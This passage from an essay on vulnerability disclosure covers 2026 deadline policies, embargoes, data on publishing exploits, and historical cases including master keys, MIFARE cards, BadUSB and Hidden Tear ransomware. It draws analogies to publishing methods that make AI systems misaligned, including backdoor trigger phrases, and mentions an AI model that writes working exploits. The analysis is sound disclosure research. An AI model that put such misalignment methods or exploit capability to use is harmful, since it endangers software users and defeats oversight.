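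In October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public from the start. Bressers welcomed this mainly as relief for volunteers, who now sometimes receive a hundred reports a month. He admitted that he was speculating about how well public reporting would work.

### The deadlines announced in 2026

Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it. On 13 November, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced that the team would drop the extra 30 days immediately and then shorten the 90-day deadline. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out shorter deadlines for the flaws the company reports to others.

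| Policy | Starts | Deadline after the report | Extra time after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, "Full 90" | 13 November 2026 | 90 days | None |
| Project Zero, "Full 60" | 2 February 2027 | 60 days | None |
| Project Zero, "Full 30" | 3 January 2028 | 30 days | None |
| Anthropic, high and critical severity | 1 January 2027 (previously 90 days) | 30 days | 30 days before full technical details (previously 45) |
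| Anthropic, all other flaws | 1 January 2027 (previously 90 days) | 45 days | 30 days before full technical details (previously 45) |

If a vendor patched a flaw on day 80, Project Zero used to publish the details on day 110. It now publishes them on day 90. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting another month gives users a false sense of secrecy. Language models have also made it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has little time to negotiate over each one.

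Project Zero considered shortening its disclosure deadline. Vendors warned that this would expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that some vendors would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

Project Zero now makes few exceptions. It will publish sooner if the vendor asks, and may do so if someone else has already made the details public. It follows Google's separate policy for flaws under active attack. It still occasionally allows more time, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown. The list of exceptions no longer includes a vendor's refusal to fix a flaw, so Project Zero seems to have dropped its old practice of publishing as soon as a vendor refused.

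Anthropic also cites rediscovery. It says its old policy assumed that people worked at human speed and rarely found the same bug, and that neither assumption still holds. It reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but neither Anthropic nor Silvanovich gives a rate to compare with the 2017 estimates.

Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer, instead of 30. It keeps a seven-day deadline for flaws under active attack. It will negotiate over flaws that need a change to a technical standard or affect software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed.

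The two policies differ on severity. Anthropic allows less time for serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Both positions are defensible, because a serious flaw does more damage whether an attacker finds it during the embargo or the finder publishes it without a patch.

A shorter deadline doesn't guarantee a faster fix. When Anthropic cut its deadline for serious flaws to 30 days, it was still withholding details of some it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) observes that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long.

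OpenAI's October plan focuses on who should know and doesn't set the length of the embargo. The plan followed a two-month response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures involving several parties as people use AI to examine the same basic software.

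Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the plan's five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for example.
3. Those running the response bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
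5. After the patch is out, they publish guidance and help people install it.

Maintainers decide who learns of a flaw before the public by considering what part each organisation plays in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can handle sensitive information. They give each one only the details its job requires. They would revisit the schedule if the flaw leaked, attackers used it, a public patch revealed it or work on the fix stalled. This is more flexible than a fixed deadline, but it gives a slow maintainer less reason to hurry.

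### When secrecy is worth the trouble

Red Hat argues for keeping coordination. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) maintains that a process run by people who trust one another is still needed despite the speed of AI. *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (MuyLinux, 2026) makes the same case in more detail, arguing that specialists still have to confirm each finding, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators what to do. Red Hat sells a Linux distribution and benefits from early warnings, but the argument holds for any company that has to prepare its own update.

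Sceptics reply that trust among insiders can't stop outsiders from finding the same flaw. Open Source Security (2026) declared in May that the age of embargoes was over. A month earlier, Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for open-source projects, had been tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret.

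Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that how long a flaw stays hidden depends on what it took to find. Almost anyone can find a flaw that a small model detects on a desktop computer, but one that cost a leading laboratory tens of thousands of dollars in computing may stay hidden for longer. Dahlman also pointed out that dropping an embargo doesn't speed up a fix, and may delay it by interrupting the people working on it.

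An embargo is worth having when few people hold the secret, outsiders are unlikely to find it soon, and something useful happens before the embargo ends. Dirty Frag's embargo failed because outsiders could read the fix. With Copy Fail, the secret lasted long enough, but distributors did not use the time. The Spectre and Meltdown embargo had far too many members to be safe, but it still did a lot of good because members spent the months it lasted building defences.

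The tradeoff also changes during an embargo. Early on, the vendor may have no patch, so another week of secrecy can be very valuable. Once most users have the patch, another week protects only those who haven't installed it, while keeping useful details from defenders. It makes sense to end the embargo when the remaining work no longer justifies the risk that someone else will find the flaw first. For a method that makes AI systems misaligned, that risk depends partly on whether AI agents can reinvent a training method as easily as they now find bugs.

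## Does publishing working exploits help defenders or attackers more?

When an embargo ends, the finder has to decide whether to publish a working exploit along with the description of the flaw. Klaus defended full disclosure, arguing that it made vendors and administrators act faster, while Ranum and Culp objected that it gave criminals the means to attack. Researchers have since tested both claims with data. Their results are hard to compare because the announcement, the patch and the exploit often come out within days of one another, and attackers can learn something from each.

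### Faster patches and more attacks

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined CERT/CC's notes on flaws with a SecurityFocus database in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), and concluded that early disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner. Vendors also patched flaws faster when CERT/CC had disclosed them. Publicity may not explain that whole difference, because people may have taken the more serious flaws to CERT/CC. Still, Klaus seems to have been right that vendors respond to publicity.

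Attackers also respond to disclosure. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic to them is suspect. They counted attempts to exploit each of 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

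Three analyses of the counts gave different results. A simple comparison of averages suggested that publishing a secret flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on each machine, and that patching a published flaw removed 0.48. A regression that accounted for differences between flaws estimated that publishing added only 0.11 attacks, and that patching added 0.17 instead of reducing them. A third model, which also accounted for the passage of time, estimated that patching removed about 31 attacks a day. That figure can't describe a typical case, because the honeypots averaged less than one attack a day for each flaw.

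All three methods indicate that publication without a patch brought more attacks, but they give different results for the effect of a patch, probably because only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked. A simpler and more believable result is that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one. This suggests that attackers were learning from the patches.

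Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched Symantec's records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for 312 days on average before disclosure, usually against very few machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

Part of that jump may come from a change in what the researchers counted. Before disclosure they counted downloads of the malicious files, and afterwards they counted detections by anti-virus software, which generally can't recognise an attack until somebody has described it. The 18 flaws are also unusual in that criminals already had working exploits for all of them. An attacker who has kept an exploit quiet to preserve its value has little reason to hold back once everyone knows about the flaw. The study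 is good evidence that disclosure ends this restraint, but it doesn't show what happens to a flaw that nobody was attacking.

Neither study separates full disclosure from more cautious kinds, but *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) does. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets than limited disclosure did. The total volume of attacks did not change, according to a Temple University course summary of the paper. Attackers did more of their work early and then moved on, which is still bad for defenders because they are least prepared in the first weeks.

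### Exploit first or patch first

Most flaws never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) checked 75,807 flaws against two public collections of exploits and found code for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. Half of those exploits appeared within two days of the flaw's publication, but the average was 91 days because some took years. These dates cover only published code, so they don't show when attacks began or what exploits criminals had in private.

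Some exploits are published before the patch and others after it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at 11,079 public exploits and found that 14% came out before the patch and 50% within a month after it. The best-known work on whether publishing exploits helps defenders or attackers is about this order. It was done by Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, which analysed Kenna's data.

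Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) tracked 473 flaws published in 2019 that attackers had used, comparing how quickly organisations fixed each flaw with how quickly attacks on it spread. Attackers gained ground faster in about 9 of the 15 months studied, and in 12 of the 15 when the exploit came out before the patch. The company's announcement, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), reported that attackers had a 47-day head start.

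*Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) repeated the comparison on nearly 60,000 flaws and scans from almost 500 organisations, and the head start grew to 98 days. Kenna warned readers not to dwell on the exact number, because it grows with the length of the period studied. It then tested three explanations:

- Early exploits might make organisations fix flaws sooner. In fact organisations took an average of 63 days when the exploit came first and 53 when the patch did.
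- Early exploits might only make attacks easier to *detect*, by helping security companies write detection rules. But those rules tended to appear later when the exploit came first, perhaps because nobody had coordinated the release.
- Early exploits might help attackers. This was the explanation left standing, and Kenna concluded that publishing exploits before patches harms defenders.

That conclusion is probably right, but the 98 days are weaker evidence for it than they look, because Kenna measured the timing of attacks from the date of the patch. Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 March and attacks begin on 20 April. If the vendor patched the flaw on 11 March, the attacks came 40 days after the patch. If the vendor patched it on 30 April, they came 10 days before the patch. The attackers seem to have gained 50 days in the second case, even though they attacked on the same date in both.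 Many flaws whose exploits precede their patches will have been patched late, so some of the head start is due to the vendor's delay.

The comparison of repair times has a similar problem. It counts from when the flaw entered the public list, so it can include time when no patch existed. It also measures how quickly customers installed patches, whereas Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang measured how quickly vendors wrote them. Kenna's claim that early exploits don't bring quicker patch releases therefore goes beyond its data, and the two results can both be true.

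Kenna also found that, among attacked flaws, those with public exploit code saw 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations. Attackers targeted about one in five flaws with public code and roughly one in forty without it. But exploit writers and criminals both favour flaws that are easy to exploit and found in popular products. In the podcast *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?*, Kenna's own researchers conceded that the link between code on GitHub and attacks is a correlation. Duo points out that the 2020 report counted both attackers' own code and tests written for defenders as "exploit code". About two thirds of the attacked flaws had no published code, so attackers do not depend on it.

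### What the newer measurements change

The older figures for attackers' delay are out of date. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracked 138 flaws disclosed and attacked in 2023 and found that attackers took an average of five days to start, whereas attacks on the 2003 honeypots took weeks to begin. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites the five-day figure but also gives reason for caution about such dates, including its own.

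Researchers at Luxembourg's computer emergency centre tried to measure the gap between attack and patch for every flaw in their database with evidence of exploitation. In their first attempt, 40% of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates on which somebody had published an exploit, because one data collector had filed the two under the same heading. When the researchers corrected this, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Any study with the same mistake in its data would show attacks beginning the moment an exploit is published, because it would be counting one event twice.

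Even after several corrections, most of the remaining attack dates were the dates when a catalogue listed a flaw as exploited, which could be years after the first attack. Of 3,758 flaws, only 590 had dates for both an attack and a patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could show for only 59 of these that the evidence of a patch came after the evidence of an attack, with a median gap of 7.6 days. The older studies had even sparser records, so their averages deserve at least as much suspicion.

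*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tested whether a surge in disclosures leads to a surge in attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The American firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not use the model. The number of the American firms' flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

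The *share* of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Some of that fall is because the list of flaws grew, so the same number of attacked flaws makes up a smaller share. Mosk attributes most of the fall to flaws that were already being attacked when they became public, which fits with the firms finding flaws before criminals did. Anthropic chose the firms, and the comparison group works under different disclosure rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

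This result limits what anyone can conclude from Bilge and Dumitras. Disclosure may multiply attacks on a flaw that criminals already have, but they take no interest in most flaws, and publishing many more doesn't seem to have given them more they can use. But Mosk counted disclosures, and firms rarely include an exploit when they announce a flaw in their own product. None of the 2026 studies repeats Kenna's comparison of exploits released before and after the patch.

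### What defenders do with an exploit

A description of a flaw tells administrators which versions of a program have it. With a working exploit, they can test whether an attack succeeds on their own machines, where an unusual setting or an existing defence may block it. Vendors also use exploits to reproduce reported flaws. Vidstrom (2002), in *Full Disclosure of Vulnerabilities*, says that publication also helps companies that make security scanners. If nobody publishes the details, each company has to work them out separately while its customers wait for a test.

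Administrators can also test a patch by running the exploit before and after installing the update. If the exploit still works afterward, the patch has failed or never took effect. If it stops working, that is weaker evidence that the flaw is fixed, because a patch can block one route to it and leave another open.

Defenders need the details of an exploit most when they write detection rules, which search a computer's records for signs of a particular attack, such as a request to an unusual address on a website. In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) looked at 45 flaws, mostly in web applications. Their rules needed 136 specific values, such as file names and web addresses. The public descriptions of the flaws contained only 5 of these values, and the exploits contained the rest, since an exploit has to include what it sends.

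Shoaib and colleagues built a program that reads a public exploit, without running it, and writes detection rules. These rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws in recorded data. For 31 of those flaws, the rules could only flag a request to the vulnerable part of the site, which an analyst would still have to investigate. For the other 12, they recognised the attack itself and raised no false alarms on about 27,000 harmless requests.

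People currently write these rules by hand, which is slow. For 33 of the 45 flaws, an exploit was public before the first rule was published, by a median of 22 days. During that time, attackers could run the exploit unchanged, while defenders first had to turn it into a rule. Automatic rule-writing could remove much of that disadvantage, but only for exploits in a form the program can read.

Finally, defenders can use public exploits to decide what to fix first. No organisation can fix everything at once, and attackers used only 3.7% of the flaws in Kenna's larger study, so a public exploit helps by warning which flaws are more likely to be attacked. Vidstrom thought it also gave administrators an argument for persuading reluctant managers to spend money. But to set priorities, defenders need only know that an exploit exists. And if publication itself attracts attacks, the publisher creates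 part of the danger that the exploit warns about.

None of these uses requires the exploit to be public. A finder could give it only to the vendor, the makers of scanners and the people who write detection rules. Vidstrom doubted this could last, because security testers at so many organisations also need the details, and asked who would decide which of them to trust.

### Metasploit

People disagree most about tools that collect exploits and make them easy to use. The best known is Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003 and the security company Rapid7 bought in 2009. Its exploits all work in much the same way. The user picks one, names a target and chooses what code to run after breaking in, so even someone who could never write or repair an exploit can use Metasploit.

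Critics say that publishing working exploits does criminals' work for them. This extends Ranum's complaint about script kiddies, who now have a better tool. Vidstrom answered in 2002 that unskilled attackers mostly deface websites, while anyone capable of serious harm can write their own exploits. That argument is weaker now, because a criminal who can install software on thousands of machines can do serious harm without being skilled, and skilled criminals save time by using code that somebody else has tested.

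Metasploit's supporters reply that companies need it to test their systems and train their staff. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses, and testers who can't use criminals' methods will miss what criminals would find. Security staff also need realistic attacks to practise on, or they won't know whether their alarms work until a real intruder arrives. If Metasploit disappeared, criminals would go on trading exploits privately, but many small organisations would have nothing to test with.

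Publishing an exploit for BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote-control feature, helped both attackers and defenders. Microsoft released a patch in May 2019, and Metasploit's developers published the exploit that September. By November, criminals were using it to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on other people's machines. Microsoft reported that its security software already recognised the attack, because its staff had written a detection rule for the Metasploit version in early September. Customers with that software benefited from the publication, but people who had neither the software nor the patch were worse off.

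Some publishers try to improve the balance by releasing a defence with each attack. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* describes how Endgame, a security company that later joined forces with Elastic, published a tool for altering malicious programs until anti-virus models stopped detecting them, along with the best defence it knew. Endgame's researchers also asked people with no stake in a release to debate it beforehand, and avoided tools that would give attackers an easy advantage. They pointed out that criminals already had easier ways to evade anti-virus software. Whether attackers already have easier methods is a reasonable test for a new tool, but Metasploit would find it harder to pass, since much of what it does is make attacks easier.

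AI is changing how much defenders and attackers gain from published exploits. Mosk describes how Claude Mythos Preview, given a short instruction and a program, can look for a flaw and return a working exploit with little human help. A tester or criminal with a model like that has less need for a published exploit. Withholding an exploit still helps against people without such a model, but it probably delays attackers less than it did in 2019.

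### Before the patch or after it

The evidence against publishing a working exploit before a patch exists is fairly strong, despite the flaws in each study. Attackers can use the exploit immediately, while most defenders can only disable the affected software or feature, or watch for intruders. Publicity makes vendors patch faster, but a finder can get much of that benefit by setting a disclosure deadline without releasing the exploit. The main exception is a flaw that criminals are already using widely, because they gain little from another copy of the exploit and defenders may urgently need one to write detection rules.

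Once a patch is out, it is much less clear whether publishing an exploit helps defenders or attackers more. Attackers can already use the patch to locate the flaw, so the exploit only saves them some work. How much harm that does depends on how many machines remain unpatched. In Kenna's data, organisations fixed half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took about 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP software. Holding back an exploit for a month would protect many users of Google and Microsoft products but hardly any users of Linux and SAP software.

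Kenna recommended a longer gap between patch and exploit, and praised Project Zero for adding 30 days. Project Zero has since dropped the extra 30 days because attackers now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly. But that is mainly a reason to publish the description promptly. A finder can do so and still, for the first few weeks, share the exploit only with people who write scanners and detection rules, as Openwall's rules already allow in part. If one of those people leaks it, the damage is smaller than during an embargo because users can already install a patch.

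## What has security done when no patch was possible?

The evidence on embargoes and exploits comes almost entirely from software that somebody could update. But some flaws are in locks, plastic cards or memory sticks. The manufacturer can design a better model, but the old ones stay in use until their owners pay to replace them. There are also publications that teach people to build an attack rather than describing a flaw. The attack might be ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. In both cases, researchers have had to decide what to publish with no patch to wait for. People who have a method for making AI systems misaligned usually face the same decision.

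### The locks of 1851

For decades the London lockmaker Bramah displayed a lock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. A rival firm, Chubb, sold another lock that the public thought unpickable. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, who had come to the Great Exhibition to represent an American lockmaker, opened both. *Spectacles of Security* (Churchill, 2015) reports that Hobbs picked Chubb's lock in less than half an hour, though the firm was still disputing the result in 1890. Bramah's lock took him 51 hours over 16 days.

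Some journalists refused to explain Hobbs's methods in case burglars learned from them, and The Times worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people. In 1853, Hobbs and Dodd replied in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* that burglars already knew more than locksmiths could teach them, so silence kept only honest people ignorant. They compared publishing the methods to the recent exposure of adulterated milk, which they said had taught milkmen nothing new but had made their customers careful.

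Churchill's evidence suggests instead that the publicity did little harm because burglars had no use for Hobbs's method. The method seems to have been new even to most British experts. George Price, a safe-maker, made many enquiries in the 1850s and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later he examined 36 safe-breakings, only two of which involved lock-picking. The thieves who stole a shipment of gold from the South-Eastern Railway in 1855 got past Chubb's locks by copying the keys.

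The good it did is also hard to judge. Lockmakers patented a series of new designs in the 1850s, several meant to defeat Hobbs's method, although a change in patent law also encouraged applications. Chubb's sales roughly doubled over the decade, but many households kept their older, cheaper locks. In 1865, burglars in the City of London ignored the lock on a jeweller's safe and forced the door. Churchill argues that the lock-picking contests had made manufacturers concentrate on locks and neglect the safes around them. If so, publishing an impressive attack led defenders to focus on stopping it while criminals used other methods.

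### Master keys

The lock trade later became more secretive. *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, by Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, quotes a 1953 manual on opening safes that advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered it. Blaze had just found out how strongly locksmiths still felt about secrecy.

Many offices, universities and blocks of flats use master-keyed locks, in which each door has its own key and a single master key opens them all. In *Rights Amplification in Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks*, Blaze (2003) showed that someone with the key to one door could work out the master key with little skill or money and without leaving evidence. In a fact sheet for the public, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), he wrote that the only completely effective simple defence was to stop using master keys.

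Blaze first tried something like coordinated disclosure. He finished the research in autumn 2002 and quietly sent details to people in the lock trade, law enforcement and security. By January he had some evidence that the method was circulating among criminals, and decided that a public warning would now do more good than harm. The New York Times put the story on the front page of its business section.

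Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, reports receiving angry letters from locksmiths about a method for copying master keys. Most complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. A few added that it could not possibly work. The first two complaints are compatible if "everyone" means locksmiths, though Blaze thought the complaints cancelled each other out. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote in *Master Key Copying Revealed* that the technique was more than a century old and that a standard trade course taught it, but a tenant with a grudge might still not have known about it.

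Blaze's better argument concerns the customers. He had been told that the trade had known about the weakness for over fifty years without warning them. Some lock designs resisted the attack, but they sold poorly because buyers didn't know why they might want one, so secrecy reduced demand for a fix that already existed.

The programmer Bram Cohen disputed Blaze's argument in a reply to *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Cohen, 2003). He asked why Blaze had not checked with a single locksmith before calling the attack new, whether Blaze had looked into what better locks cost to make, and whether he knew how often burglars used each way of getting in. The last question is the most serious, because Victorian burglars cared little about lock-picking. Blaze's essay and fact sheet contain no figures on how often burglars use each method.

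Once the method was published, building managers could fit ordinary locks and keep the keys in a locked cabinet, or divide a building into several smaller systems so that a forged master key opened only one department. But each owner had to hear about the problem, understand it and pay for the change. For that reason, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses master keys as an example of a problem whose fix is very difficult to spread. Nobody seems to have counted how many owners changed their locks, or how many people forged keys after reading about the method.

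### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card that people hold up to a reader to open a door or pay a fare. The Dutch company NXP said it had sold about two billion by 2008. London used the card for its Oyster travel card, and the Netherlands was about to introduce it nationwide as the OV-chipkaart. NXP kept the card's encryption secret. In December 2007 two researchers in Germany, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz, presented part of how the encryption worked and held back the rest because they feared being sued.

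A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen went further. Two of its members, Garcia and Jacobs (2016), recall in *The Fall of a Tiny Star* that by February 2008 the group expected to break the card's encryption and was already worried about leaks. Everyone moved into one office and encrypted all their messages and files. On 7 March they opened a secured door at the university with a cloned card.

The researchers had already agreed to tell the government, tell NXP, warn the public and publish the scientific details several months later. The head of the university informed the government that day. Experts from the Dutch intelligence service came to see the attack on Saturday, and over the weekend the government tightened access to sensitive buildings and alerted friendly agencies abroad. NXP heard on Sunday and was unhappy that the government had been told first. The public warning came on Wednesday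 12 March.

Telling the vendor, NXP, second broke with the usual order. It made sense because NXP couldn't repair cards already in use, whereas a ministry could post a guard at the door within a day. The ministry could act on a convincing demonstration, without the mathematics.

NXP's Dutch director proposed working with the researchers under a confidentiality agreement. Bart Jacobs, who led the group, refused to sign because the agreement could have stopped him from talking to journalists or members of parliament. The group planned to present its paper at a conference in October 2008. NXP wanted the group to wait until 2010, and warned that it would hold the university and its researchers responsible for any damage. In July 2008, NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication.

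The court refused NXP's request for an injunction on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* explains that the judge applied Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A ban would have required convincing proof of a pressing social need. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) quotes the court as saying that it had to balance interests and that scientific publication carries a lot of weight in a democratic society. The judge also found that the university had acted with due care. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) pointed out that it had withheld the details since March and had sent NXP the article in confidence in June.

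In the most quoted part of its ruling, which Silicon Semiconductor reprints, the court attributed any damage NXP suffered to the sale of a flawed chip, not to the article. Schneier (2008) fully agreed in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run*. The court's reasoning answers the question of blame well, but it doesn't settle whether the article would lead to more break-ins. A company that had bought the cards for its front door would suffer if a burglar used the research, even though it hadn't designed the chip.

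NXP's practical argument was stronger. According to Out-Law, it argued that attacks would become easy if software and equipment for them became publicly available, and that some customers would need years to change their systems. NXP was right that some would need years. ITSO, the body that oversees smartcards in British transport, ordered its members to stop issuing MIFARE Classic cards after 2009 and to have them all out of service by the end of 2016, Electronic Payments International reported. London moved faster. It planned to start with more than a million pensioners' passes, according to NFC Times, and by April 2010 it was gradually issuing cards with stronger encryption, according to SecureIDNews (2010).

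In the Netherlands, television news had shown a student walking in and out of Rotterdam metro gates on a fake day ticket, which used a simpler card with no encryption. Parliament held hearings, and the junior transport minister survived a vote of no confidence. Royal Holloway's *Migration Plan Review for the Dutch OV-Chipkaart* (2010) records that the ministry would not let operators stop accepting paper tickets locally until they had an approved plan for moving to a safer card. Even so, the OV-chipkaart will not be retired until the end of 2027, according to Mobility Payments, which still describes it as based on MIFARE Classic. The organisers put the cost of replacing it at €100 million to €150 million. The new system uses the same standard as bank cards, so security is probably not the only reason for the change.

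These dates weaken NXP's case for waiting. A delay until 2010 would have ended six years before the British deadline and seventeen years before the Dutch one. When a product takes this long to replace, a finder who waits until users are safe may never publish. Any shorter delay has to be judged by what people can do during it. Seven months was long enough to change the guards' routines and begin planning.

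The predicted wave of fraud does not seem to have come. TNO, a Dutch research institute, had advised in February 2008 that criminals could not make a business out of faking tickets. Garcia and Jacobs criticised its report at the time but later conceded that it was right about this. Publication did not get rid of the card, which Teuwen's *MIFARE Classic* found still in wide use and still vulnerable in 2024. The transport systems changed partly because a few central bodies could order millions of replacements and were under political scrutiny, while an office that used the same card on its doors had no such central body or scrutiny.

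### BadUSB

Nohl faced the same choice again in August 2014. He and Jakob Lell, his colleague at the German firm SR Labs, told the Black Hat security conference about a weakness they called BadUSB. Every USB device contains firmware, built-in software that tells the computer what kind of device it is. On many devices anyone could rewrite the firmware, so a memory stick could identify itself as a keyboard and type commands. Reinstalling the computer's operating system would not remove the problem.

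Nohl and Lell demonstrated the BadUSB attack but withheld their code. The BBC's *Attack code for 'unpatchable' USB flaw released* reports that they wanted to give manufacturers time to find a defence. Help Net Security's *Researchers release BadUSB attack code* adds that a real solution required the makers of the controlling chips to block unauthorised changes, and that it could take years to work properly. Until then, users could protect themselves only by never borrowing or lending USB devices.

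Less than two months later, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson published code at DerbyCon, another security conference. SC Magazine quotes Caudill as telling the audience that "you need to release the material so people can defend against it". A week later, in *On The Ethics of BadUSB*, Caudill (2014) wrote that manufacturers had played the threat down and that defenders had no way to test for it. He hoped that publishing would make users more wary and push manufacturers towards signed firmware, which a device accepts only if it carries the maker's digital signature.

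The two men had chosen carefully what to release. One change to a memory stick's firmware created a hidden storage area. Another defeated the stick's password protection, but only if somebody installed it before the owner set a password. A third piece of code made the stick act as a keyboard, which other devices on sale could already do. They had discussed how to make an attack that spread by itself between memory sticks and computers, but decided not to release any code for it.

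Caudill was confident that the release did not increase the risk to ordinary users, because anyone skilled enough to do serious harm with the code could have written it. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that defenders needed the code. If it saved a company's security staff some work, it presumably saved a moderately skilled attacker some work too. A better defence of the release is that leaving out the part that spreads limited the damage anyone could do with the code.

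Releasing the attack code makes most sense as a way to persuade manufacturers. The Nijmegen group could hold its details back because the Dutch government had acted on a private demonstration, but USB manufacturers had seen a public one and, by Caudill's account, showed no sign of doing anything. He did not expect quick results, because any improvement would reach only new devices, which would take years to replace the old ones. ADSecurity's *BadUSB* describes how IronKey, a brand of secure memory stick, already used signed firmware and protected the update mechanism with keys stored in hardware. A cautious buyer could act on that information, and on the advice about borrowing devices, without seeing the attack code.

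### Ransomware for teaching

Manufacturers of locks, cards and memory sticks can be embarrassed into making better ones, but ransomware has no manufacturer to embarrass, because it mostly uses ordinary encryption, which works as intended. In August 2015 Utku Sen, a security researcher in Turkey, published the source code of working ransomware called Hidden Tear. SecurityWeek (2016) reports that it came with a legal warning to use it only for education, which criminals ignored.

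Sen had expected this and deliberately weakened the code. Hidden Tear's encryption contained a flaw that would let him recover victims' files, and the published code encrypted only files in a folder named "test". For a second project, EDA2, he built a backdoor into the control panel where criminals would store their victims' keys.

The safeguard worked at least once. SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware* reports that Sen said he had broken the encryption of Cryptear.B, a program criminals built from Hidden Tear's code. The safeguard failed with another program, Magic. Tripwire recounts that the criminals had put their control panel on a free hosting service, which shut it down after a complaint, and Sen could no longer reach the keys. The criminals then offered to help every victim for free if he removed his code from the internet and paid them three bitcoins.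 He withdrew both projects.

By then other people had copies of the code. Bonderud (2016) counted 24 criminal variants by February of that year, and Trend Micro described more that August, including two that seemed unfinished. WatchGuard's *Hidden Tear* notes that criminals removed the backdoor from the code and still use versions of it. Anyone who can read a program's code can look for a deliberate weakness in it, especially after the author has publicly explained how he recovered a victim's files.

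The number of variants doesn't show how many people lost files, or how many of the criminals would otherwise have used different ransomware. Still, publication clearly gave attackers something they used, and it is hard to find a benefit that offsets this. MalwareTech (2016) argued that a student who understands how a standard method encrypts files already understands how ransomware does it. Teaching encryption did not require publishing a complete program with a payment system and a control server.

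Whereas Caudill and Wilson had left out the most dangerous part of their code, Sen published his and relied on being able to undo the damage. That would work only if criminals left the flaw in place and kept their servers running, and he controlled neither. A researcher who publishes a misalignment recipe with a built-in weakness, such as a phrase that switches off the bad behaviour, would face a similar problem, because whoever retrains the model can change the training data.

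### Should defenders make new viruses?

The antivirus industry had long avoided this problem by following stricter rules. Its researchers customarily shared live samples only with colleagues they had vetted, and most companies forbade their staff to create viruses. Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* quotes an account of these self-imposed restrictions, which the main testing bodies also followed.

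In 2006 an outsider, the American magazine Consumer Reports, broke the rule by creating 5,500 variants of known viruses with the help of a laboratory. It ran them against 12 antivirus products to test how well the products handled new viruses. Most products at the time relied on signatures, which are descriptions of viruses somebody has already caught. Dunn (2006) wrote that creating such variants had long been considered a technical taboo, and that critics accused the magazine of possibly adding to the virus problem.

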